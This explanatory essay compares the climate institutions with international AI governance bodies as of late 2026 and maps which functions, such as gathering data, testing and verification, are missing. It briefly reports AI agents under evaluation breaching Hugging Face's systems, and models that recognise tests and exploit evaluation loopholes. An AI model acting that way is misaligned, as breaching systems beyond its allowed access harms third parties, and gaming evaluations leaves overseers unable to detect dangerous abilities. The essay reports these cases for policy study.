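# An international AI body on the model of the climate institutions: what is missing and what it would need to do first

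## What the climate institutions do

Proposals for an international body on artificial intelligence (AI) often take climate change as their model. Since the 1980s, governments have set up a scientific panel on the climate, signed a treaty under which they report their emissions, and agreed on methods that make the reports comparable. AI has a scientific panel too, which the United Nations (UN) appointed in February 2026. But no international body collects comparable data from AI developers and governments, tests AI systems by common methods, or oversees obligations. How far the climate model could fill those gaps depends on what each climate body does.

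Many comparisons with the climate institutions name only the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the AI website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, includes the line "There is no IPCC for AI". In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), Hughes lists biodiversity, chemical pollution, antimicrobial resistance and digital technology among the fields where people have looked to the IPCC as a model.

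The IPCC assesses published research, which is one of several jobs the climate institutions do. Observation networks measure the atmosphere, the oceans and the land. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the climate treaty of 1992, states report their emissions and negotiate further agreements. Separate funds help poorer countries take part. The British government's figure for the United Kingdom's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, 290 million tonnes, shows how these jobs connect.

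### From fuel records to a national inventory

Continuous measurement of carbon dioxide in the air goes back to the International Geophysical Year of 1957, a research effort by almost 70 countries. The American scientist Charles Keeling used funding from it to set up the first permanent measurement on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, according to the International Science Council. Since 1992 the Global Climate Observing System has linked many climate observing networks. Zillman, a former president of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), writes in *A History of Climate Activities* (2009) that the system's purpose is to supply observations to the IPCC, the UNFCCC and climate research. He also thought it was seriously short of resources.

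Readings from Mauna Loa give the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They do not give the amount that Britain released. For that, governments mostly count fuel. Their statisticians need two inputs, both of which appear in the GHG Management Institute's *Other terms*, a glossary. Activity data measure how much of something people did in a period, such as the tonnes of fuel they burned in a year. An emission factor converts that activity into a quantity of gas, and often comes from averaging sample measurements. For each source of emissions:

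emissions = activity data × emission factor

A country calculates its net emissions by adding up what sources such as power stations, cars, boilers and cement works emit, then subtracting what forests and other sinks remove. The national inventory is the full list, broken down by source and gas.

*2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) reports a British inventory total of 290 million tonnes. This covers emissions inside British territory and leaves out international flights and shipping, as well as emissions from foreign factories making goods for British buyers. Statisticians who count all greenhouse gases by consumption get a considerably higher total. Neither boundary is uniquely correct, but countries can compare their figures because they have agreed to use the same one.

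The IPCC writes the rules for this counting. It set up a task force on national inventories in 1998, as the IPCC's *Timeline* (2024) records, and issued its main guidelines in 2006 at the request of the UNFCCC's member states. Every party to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under the UNFCCC, must now use those guidelines, according to the UNFCCC's *National Inventory Reports*. The guidelines offer tiers of methods, from a default for countries with few data to detailed modelling for countries with good data. The IPCC designed the tiers so that detailed estimates can be combined to a common minimum level of detail, at which every country's figures can be compared.

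### Carbon dioxide equivalent

Carbon dioxide is only one of seven gases in the inventory, and a tonne of methane warms the climate more than a tonne of carbon dioxide does. To add the gases together, statisticians weight each by its global warming potential: its warming influence over 100 years relative to that of carbon dioxide. The result is a quantity in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e:

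total in CO2e = sum over all gases of (tonnes of gas × warming potential)

Carbon dioxide has a global warming potential of 1 by definition. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report gives methane a potential of 28, so a million tonnes of methane counts as 28 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent (CO2e). The British total for 2024 is 373 million tonnes of CO2e, of which 290 million is carbon dioxide and 83 million is other greenhouse gases.

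Expressing other greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent requires choosing a time horizon. Methane leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide, so a 20-year horizon would give it far more weight than the 100-year horizon governments settled on. Under UNFCCC rules, all parties must take the values from the same IPCC report. A common unit of this sort requires both physics and an agreement to accept the same simplification.

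The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimates the uncertainty of the 2024 emissions total at 2.6%, using a simulation that varies all the inputs within their plausible ranges. A change of method can alter an estimate by about as much. In the February 2026 release, the department's estimate for 1990 fell by 20 million tonnes, about 2.5%, largely because statisticians had adopted a new way to reconstruct old landfill data. Whenever a method changes, they recalculate the whole series back to 1990 so that the trend is calculated by one consistent method.

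Outsiders check the figures in two ways. Reviewers, including a UNFCCC team, examine the inventory each year. Britain also runs a network of stations that sample the air, and researchers estimate emissions from the concentrations measured there. Their results have agreed with the inventory, within its margins of uncertainty, for the years since 2012. The University of Bristol's *UK Deriving Emissions linked to Climate Change Network (UK DECC Network)* shows that every station measures carbon dioxide, but the programme estimates British emissions only of other gases. Confidence in the 290 million tonnes therefore rests mainly on fuel statistics and on the reviewers' ability to interpret them. The department that publishes the inventory also funds the stations, so the check is less independent in its funding than in its method.

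### What the IPCC adds

The IPCC's main work is producing scientific assessments, which are structured expert judgements of what existing research shows and how certain the findings are. The panel does no new research and monitors no climate data itself, according to *Eighth Session of Working Group Three and the 24th Session*, a record of its 2005 meetings. It draws on thousands of published papers to produce large reports every five to eight years, with shorter special reports in between. Volunteer scientists write the reports, and the panel's 195 members, which are governments, approve the summary of each one line by line. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and adaptation to it, and ways of cutting emissions.

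Researchers combine national figures, such as Britain's 290 million tonnes, into global totals and estimate how much warming would follow from different future emissions. IPCC authors then assess how reliable that research is. Governments requested one such assessment under the Paris Agreement, and in 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and the related emission pathways.

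*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three tasks that people tend to conflate: generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus on it. The IPCC does the second and third. It leaves the first to universities, laboratories, observation networks and national statistical offices, without which it would have had far less to assess. An AI body modelled only on the IPCC would also need other institutions to generate its evidence.

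### Reporting, negotiating and paying

Article 12 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* requires each state to submit a greenhouse gas inventory, "using comparable methodologies", and to describe the steps it is taking to carry out the treaty. The secretariat publishes what it receives, but it merges information that a state marks as confidential into aggregate figures before passing it on. *UK Greenhouse Gas Inventory, 1990 to 2024* (Brown, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) is the latest British submission. It contains a main report, annexes and standard tables in a format common to all countries.

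The same figures are then used to track promises. A binding agreement creates legal obligations for the states that join it, and the climate treaties have tried more than one kind. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and obliges it to report on progress. Britain has promised to cut its net emissions by at least 68% from their base-year level by 2030 and by at least 81% by 2035. In 2024 its emissions were 53% below that level. Both the promises and the 53% figure depend on an inventory going back to 1990.

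Every two years the parties to the Paris Agreement must also submit a broader transparency report, covering their emissions inventory, their progress, the effects of climate change on them and the support they give or need. Experts review each report, and other governments then question the country about it in what the rules call a "facilitative" session. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By November 2026, parties had submitted 140 reports and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to a draft decision from that month's climate conference in Antalya, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

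Negotiation is a separate and less dependable activity. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the Antalya conference ended without agreement on a "pact". Ten months earlier, the United States had announced in a memorandum that it would leave both the UNFCCC and the IPCC (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*).

All of this costs money that many governments do not have, so the convention entitles developing countries to technical and financial help with their reports. Developed countries had to submit their first report within six months of joining. Developing countries had three years, or longer if the money came later, and the poorest could report when they chose. The IPCC has a trust fund that pays for delegates and experts from developing countries and economies in transition to travel to its meetings. Even with their travel paid for, they do not take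 part on equal terms. Hughes, who has studied the panel since 2008, found that authors from poorer countries often lack time, access to journals or a reliable internet connection, and that less research has been published about the places they come from.

### How the bodies came about

These institutions developed piecemeal. In October 1980 the WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought leading climate scientists from different disciplines to Villach, Austria. The scientists left convinced that the problem was serious, but few outsiders read their statement. A second Villach meeting, in October 1985, drew scientists from 29 countries and had much more effect. Earlier work had concentrated on carbon dioxide, but these scientists had added up the effects of all the greenhouse gases. They found that, before the middle of the 21st century,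 the combined effect could equal that of a doubling of carbon dioxide. They asked the three organisations to arrange periodic assessments and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention.

According to Zillman, the WMO's 1987 congress wanted climate assessments to run under the guidance of governments, not solely through scientists acting in a personal capacity. The WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC on those terms in 1988. That December, the UN General Assembly gave it a first task that included suggesting elements for a possible climate convention, according to the IPCC's history.

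The IPCC approved its first report in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations within months. It gave the work on policy options to a new negotiating committee and left the IPCC to supply the science. The committee finished the text of the UNFCCC in May 1992, 155 countries signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June, and it took effect in 1994. Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005. In 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2°C.

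Whether the IPCC was quick or very slow to launch depends on the starting point. It took three years from the second Villach meeting, while the OECD essay's figure of "nearly a decade to launch" fits a count from the first. Binding emission targets took twenty years from the second meeting.

### The same functions for AI

Applying this division of labour to AI requires three more terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or chips. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Compute can be counted, like fuel, but there is no agreed factor for converting it into risk, which is one reason testing matters more for AI than for emissions.

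The work of an AI body then comes to seven functions.

| Function | Who does it for climate | What it would involve for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Observation networks; governments that compile inventories | Collecting comparable facts about frontier models, compute and the use of AI |
| Test | No close counterpart; the nearest is the sampling behind emission factors | Running evaluations by common methods |
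| Share | The UNFCCC secretariat, which publishes national reports | Passing on warnings, and accounts of harm or near-harm, across borders |
| Assess | The IPCC | Judging what the research on AI shows and how sure it is |
| Support participation | The IPCC's trust fund; aid for reporting under the UNFCCC | Giving poorer countries the money, training and access to take part |
| Negotiate | Governments meeting under the UNFCCC | Agreeing on common rules, binding or voluntary |
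| Verify | Expert reviewers; atmospheric measurement for some gases | Having someone other than the reporting party check that a report is true |

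## What exists for AI at the end of 2026, and what is missing

The UN's new scientific panel assesses AI research for governments, much as the IPCC does for climate research. Other bodies and agreements cover parts of the remaining work, including an annual meeting that most governments attend, a network of government testers, and a declaration that heads of government and company executives signed. But none of them can check what a developer or a government reports.

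### The UN's panel and its annual meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel) originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The first 40 members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

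The UN AI Panel's mandate resembles the IPCC's. The panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can also issue briefs on particular themes. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026) and its first brief in September. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, the panel is made up of individual experts. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI.

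The panel has very little power to obtain evidence. The resolution does not oblige any company or government to answer the panel's questions, so it depends on what others publish or volunteer. Its funding is also limited, because the UN secretariat must support it "within existing resources" and anything more has to come from voluntary donations. The UN General Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. That is more than a year before the first members' terms end.

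Governments adopted the resolution without a vote. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) described this as a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find. The consensus ended six months later, when the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside other UN events. The panel presents its annual report, ministers speak, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary.

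The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, hardly any other meeting on AI has drawn so many governments. Much of the discussion concerned gaps between rich and poor countries. Participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries could build and govern AI as well as use it.

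The Dialogue is a weaker forum than a climate conference, where governments negotiate decisions under a treaty. So far the Dialogue has produced only a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

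### Testing and record-keeping outside the UN

Work on common testing has gone further in a smaller group. On 21 November 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco and launched a network for cooperation on AI safety, according to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom coordinates it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

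Its main product so far is a guidance document on evaluations, which the members completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the guidance's topics: defining what a test is for, choosing benchmarks to match, keeping model settings and scoring criteria comparable, drawing out what a model can really do, and logging results. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

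Much like the IPCC's inventory guidelines, this guidance is meant to let outsiders compare results from different organisations that follow it. Every party to the Paris Agreement must use the inventory guidelines, but evaluators are free to ignore the network's guidance. The network is not based on a treaty and does not include China, where many of the strongest openly available models come from.

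The OECD's policy navigator holds entries on AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and governments supply many of them. For the entry on the UN panel, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a national contact point added the text on 13 May 2026 and an OECD analyst updated it four days later. This slightly resembles climate reporting, in which national officials submit information in a common format and a secretariat maintains it. But the navigator covers what governments have decided to do about AI, and does not show how many frontier models a country's developers have trained or how much compute they used.

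The OECD has two other projects that come closer to providing the missing data. It collects AI incidents from news coverage, and in 2025 it opened a reporting framework under the G7's Hiroshima process, through which developers can voluntarily publish accounts of how they manage risk.

### WAICO

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an intergovernmental organisation for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and none belongs to the G7. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cites analysts who see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process.

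Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam joined soon after, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members and cites an estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population.

A Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. WAICO has three priorities: building capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation; matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's work on AI. None involves testing frontier models, collecting data from developers or checking reports. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and leaves open whether WAICO will give them a real say or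 lead them to adopt Chinese standards.

WAICO is not yet fully operating. By November 2026 it had 38 nominal members, and China's legislature had just become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Until more members approve it and the organisation appoints its leaders, its contribution to any of the seven functions is only planned.

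### The Paris Call

The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France presented at a meeting on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for endorsement. A version that the Dutch government posted a day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

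The text addresses several of the missing functions. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to keeping the ability to shut down their models. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on a classification of incidents and sharing information about them quickly.

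The wording becomes much more cautious where it would require action. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident sharing, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No commitment has a deadline, and the text sets no common limit on the risk a model may pose. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

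The Canadian and Dutch versions barely mention verification. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "and verification", but neither says who would verify anything.

In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Their request is good evidence that existing bodies do not do these things.

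### What the bodies cover

In the table below, "done" means an international body has a mandate for the function and carries it out. A promise without a procedure does not count. "Partly done" means the work is voluntary, reaches only some countries or covers only a small part of the function.

| Function | State at the end of 2026 | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Partly done | OECD records of national policies; voluntary accounts from some developers | Comparable figures on frontier models, compute and the use of AI |
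| Test | Partly done | Guidance from the network of national institutes | Tests that every institute runs in the same way; China's participation |
| Share | Partly done | OECD collection of news reports; a UN AI Panel brief on one incident; a promise in the Paris Call | A common definition of a serious incident; a duty to warn other states |
| Assess | Done | UN AI Panel; International AI Safety Report | Secure funding; access to evidence that developers keep private |
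| Support participation | Partly done | Regional balance on the UN AI Panel; voluntary travel funds; WAICO's plans | Steady money for poorer countries to collect data and test systems |
| Negotiate | Partly done | Global Dialogue; Paris Call; a Council of Europe treaty on human rights | A forum with a mandate to agree on rules for frontier models |
| Verify | Not done | One word in a version of the Paris Call | Anyone with the right to check a report |

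Assessment is the only function that can confidently be marked as done. Both the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report provide it. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

AI does have an international treaty, listed in the "negotiate" row, despite the common belief that there is no binding agreement. In 2024 Britain, the European Union and the United States signed a convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. It mainly protects the rights of people affected by AI systems, and signatories can choose among legislative, administrative and other measures to carry it out, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. It does not set up a system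 for reporting on frontier models or testing them.

### Why the bodies do not form one system

The description of Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls global AI governance "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". The climate institutions are fragmented too, so fragmentation alone does not explain the gaps in AI governance. The climate institutions work together because the output of one is a required input for another. For example, governments must follow the IPCC's counting rules in the greenhouse gas inventories they send to the UNFCCC.

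AI has one link of this kind. The UN AI Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, whose conclusions will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact. Everything else is voluntary. Suppose a national institute tests a new frontier model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer systems. The institute may follow the network's guidance when recording the test. If its government has signed the Paris Call, it has agreed to publish the non-sensitive part of the result, but the repository for such results does not exist yet. The UN AI Panel can cite whatever is public, but it cannot ask for the rest. If the developer is Google or Meta, even the Paris promises do not apply to it. No one has to repeat the test, warn another government or tell the panel.

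In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), to the breach and concluded that halting it gave no assurance of keeping control over more capable systems. The panel worked quickly by the IPCC's standards, but it had no right to see either company's records. Both companies signed the Paris Call in November. If it had existed in the summer, it would have given them reasons to share what they knew, but no procedure for doing so.

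Membership is another obstacle. The United States belongs to the network and the OECD, and China belongs to neither. China leads WAICO, which the United States has not joined. Both countries stayed out of the Paris Call. Of the bodies described here, only the UN's include both countries, and they have the least power to obtain data. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes states investing in their own computing infrastructure, models and regulation, and notes that many observers expect this to make coordination harder.

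The overlap also takes up governments' time, especially those with few specialists. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes and is a founding member of WAICO. France included it in this year's G7 discussions on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and Kenya's president signed the September call for a new institution. Each forum has a separate agenda, and Kenyan officials have no common report they could prepare once and send to all of them. A richer country can manage the duplication more easily, but it gets no more comparable data from it than Kenya does.

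### One body or many

A commentary in the magazine UN Today argues that a loose set of bodies suits AI better than a single institution would. It calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic because AI is so hard to define, measure and monitor that verification is close to impossible. It also argues that rules written today will need rebuilding within years. The commentary favours a coalition of major powers that agree on thresholds and categories of risk, along with coordinated evaluation standards and shared ways of reporting incidents. Governments would build these up gradually.

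Recent events give this view some support. The institutes' network changed its name and focus at a single meeting, which a treaty organisation could hardly have done. Separate bodies also limit the damage when a major power objects to one of them. The United States voted against the UN AI Panel's membership, yet its institute stayed in the network, where it intends to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. If the panel had been responsible for testing, it might have lost American testers as well as American support. Small groups may also find it easier to exchange sensitive results, such as those from tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, which no government would want to circulate to 193 states.

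The case for a single institution rests partly on legitimacy. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A coalition of major powers would leave most nations without a seat. Work also goes unclaimed when six bodies each choose their own tasks. They tend to choose convening and advising, which need few resources and offend no one, and nobody is responsible for the lack of verification. Support for a new institution also crosses the existing blocs. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, all founding members of WAICO, signed the September call alongside the leaders of Canada and Germany.

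The piecemeal approach may be too slow for AI. The UN Today commentary compares it to early aviation, but concedes that aviation rules had decades to develop and that frontier AI may allow a few years at most. The climate institutions also grew piece by piece, and they were slow to produce binding targets.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, because some functions need a single set of rules and others do not. Ten institutes can test models separately, and may catch more errors that way, provided they record the same settings and score answers alike. Training programmes can differ between regions without harm. But definitions need to be shared. If the network and WAICO each defined a serious incident differently, nobody could add or compare their counts. The climate bodies avoided this problem by leaving the counting rules to the IPCC. Governments could do the same for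 AI while keeping its many bodies, but they have not yet given any of them the job of writing such rules.

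## Why start with evidence, and the case for starting elsewhere

Governments could set up common ways of counting, testing and assessing AI before they agree to any limits on it, or they could negotiate the limits first. Most people who would model an AI body on the climate institutions prefer to start with the technical work.

The argument for starting with evidence begins with measurement. A government cannot promise to stay under a limit, or notice when another government exceeds it, unless both count in the same way. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on the OECD's monitor, which collects news stories. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more harm rather than more news coverage, so a treaty to halve AI incidents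 would not set a definite target.

An international body's findings may also be easier to trust. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt an American estimate of how much compute China has, and vice versa, but both governments might accept a figure that a mixed group of experts had worked out by a published method. Governments would also give up little by joining a body that only collects and reports evidence, since they would keep their laws, their laboratories and their freedom to ignore the findings. For the same reason, though, the body may change very little.

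### The proposals of 2023

The idea took its present form shortly before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, argued that lawmakers needed to understand AI before they regulated it. They wanted an independent expert body to establish which models exist, what they can do, what risks they pose, who is deploying them and where, and what they might look like in three years.

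Eight days later they published a fuller version with five others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven design principles. The panel would recruit experts from around the world, put science first, and confine itself to safety and security. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share details. It would stay out of regulation, develop recognised benchmarks and have stable funding. At first it would be "a purely fact-finding exercise".

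Suleyman and Schmidt admired the IPCC for doing no primary research, which they thought kept it impartial and would make an AI panel cheap. But most of the questions on their list required data that nobody was collecting, and AI had no equivalent of the statistical offices that climate assessors rely on. The fuller proposal partly addressed this by having the panel help produce metrics where none existed. Suleyman and Schmidt also expected companies to report to the panel before any law required it. If companies withheld access, the panel would compile what was public.

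Suleyman and Amodei were both running AI companies at the time, and a panel with no regulatory power would have suited them. That is a reason to ask what would follow the fact-finding, though it does not make their argument wrong. On this question, the proposal said only that the panel "could pave the way for further cooperation".

Earlier in 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had considered a wider range of options in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The group, which included Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff as well as Yoshua Bengio, described four model institutions and gave reasons to doubt each.

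| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The IPCC; similar panels on biodiversity and ozone | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International agencies for aviation and nuclear energy; the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | AI may outpace the standards; states may not take part |
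| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous technology; access alone may not help poor countries much |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, compute and advanced models together for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Developers may refuse access; the project could draw safety researchers away from them |

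Ho and colleagues thought that bringing experts to a consensus could be "a promising first step", because some risks may require international action before any harm appears. They were not confident that it would work, partly because there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI than on climate change, where 234 scientists from 66 countries had drawn on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. A commission with members from every region might also find it harder to reach a meaningful consensus, and they suggested that less formal advisory panels might respond faster.

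Their paper also ranks forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. The Financial Action Task Force goes further and checks whether countries have adopted its recommended rules. Inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still, and each step is harder to agree on. This scale may be more useful than the four models, because governments could start a body with light monitoring and strengthen it later.

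### What assessment did for the climate

Climate history only partly supports the evidence-first argument. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researchers Pouget and Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. The order of events fits that view, since the IPCC's first report came in 1990, two years before the UNFCCC. But governments were already considering a treaty when they gave the IPCC its first task. The report gave the negotiators, some of whom already wanted to negotiate, a common account of the problem.

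Governments took a different order with the ozone layer, setting limits before they had a permanent scientific panel. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited ozone-destroying chemicals and required regular scientific assessments so that governments could tighten the limits later. Scientists had already studied the problem for years by then.

The climate record is poor when judged by emissions. The world released roughly 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about two-thirds more. That would be 0.4% less than in 2025, for which Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) had projected a new high. The Global Carbon Project attributes the small fall to the growth of solar and wind power and to the Iran conflict, which disrupted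 energy supplies and reduced oil use. Total emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rose from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

Emissions might have risen even faster without the IPCC, but this can't be tested. A narrower achievement is clear. Governments accept the panel's rules for counting emissions, so they can see whose emissions rose and by how much. Emissions fell in Britain but rose in other countries with access to the same assessments. Much of that difference comes from politics, prices and industrial change, which the IPCC does not control.

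The first report did not end demands for more evidence either. In 1990 the American physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him alongside similar statements about tobacco in 1965 and AI in 2024. The paper argues that in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and the climate, industries promoted biased science and then cited the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. An AI panel could cause similar delay if governments always put off decisions until its next report.

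### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. An earlier version, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned more starkly that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

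Rules based on training compute show the risk of acting early. The European Union and the Biden administration both used the amount of training compute to identify models that might be dangerous. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more compute when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. The thresholds may therefore miss some of the models that regulators intended to cover.

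Waiting for evidence is risky partly because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so such an ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025 several developers acted without conclusive evidence, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

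The dilemma is worse for AI than it was for the climate. What scientists knew in 1990 about how carbon dioxide traps heat still holds, but a finding about an AI model may lose its value when the developer releases a new model. Developers also hold much of the best evidence. They know what data they used and what went wrong in training, and their internal models are more capable than the ones outsiders can study. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers cannot simply repeat the work.

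Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution that depends on the kind of rule a government is considering. Some rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Others govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a disclosure rule sooner, because disclosure produces evidence. If a government makes developers register their largest models and the danger turns out to be small, the main harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

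They list 15 measures of this sort, including model registration, outside risk assessments, records of compute use, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

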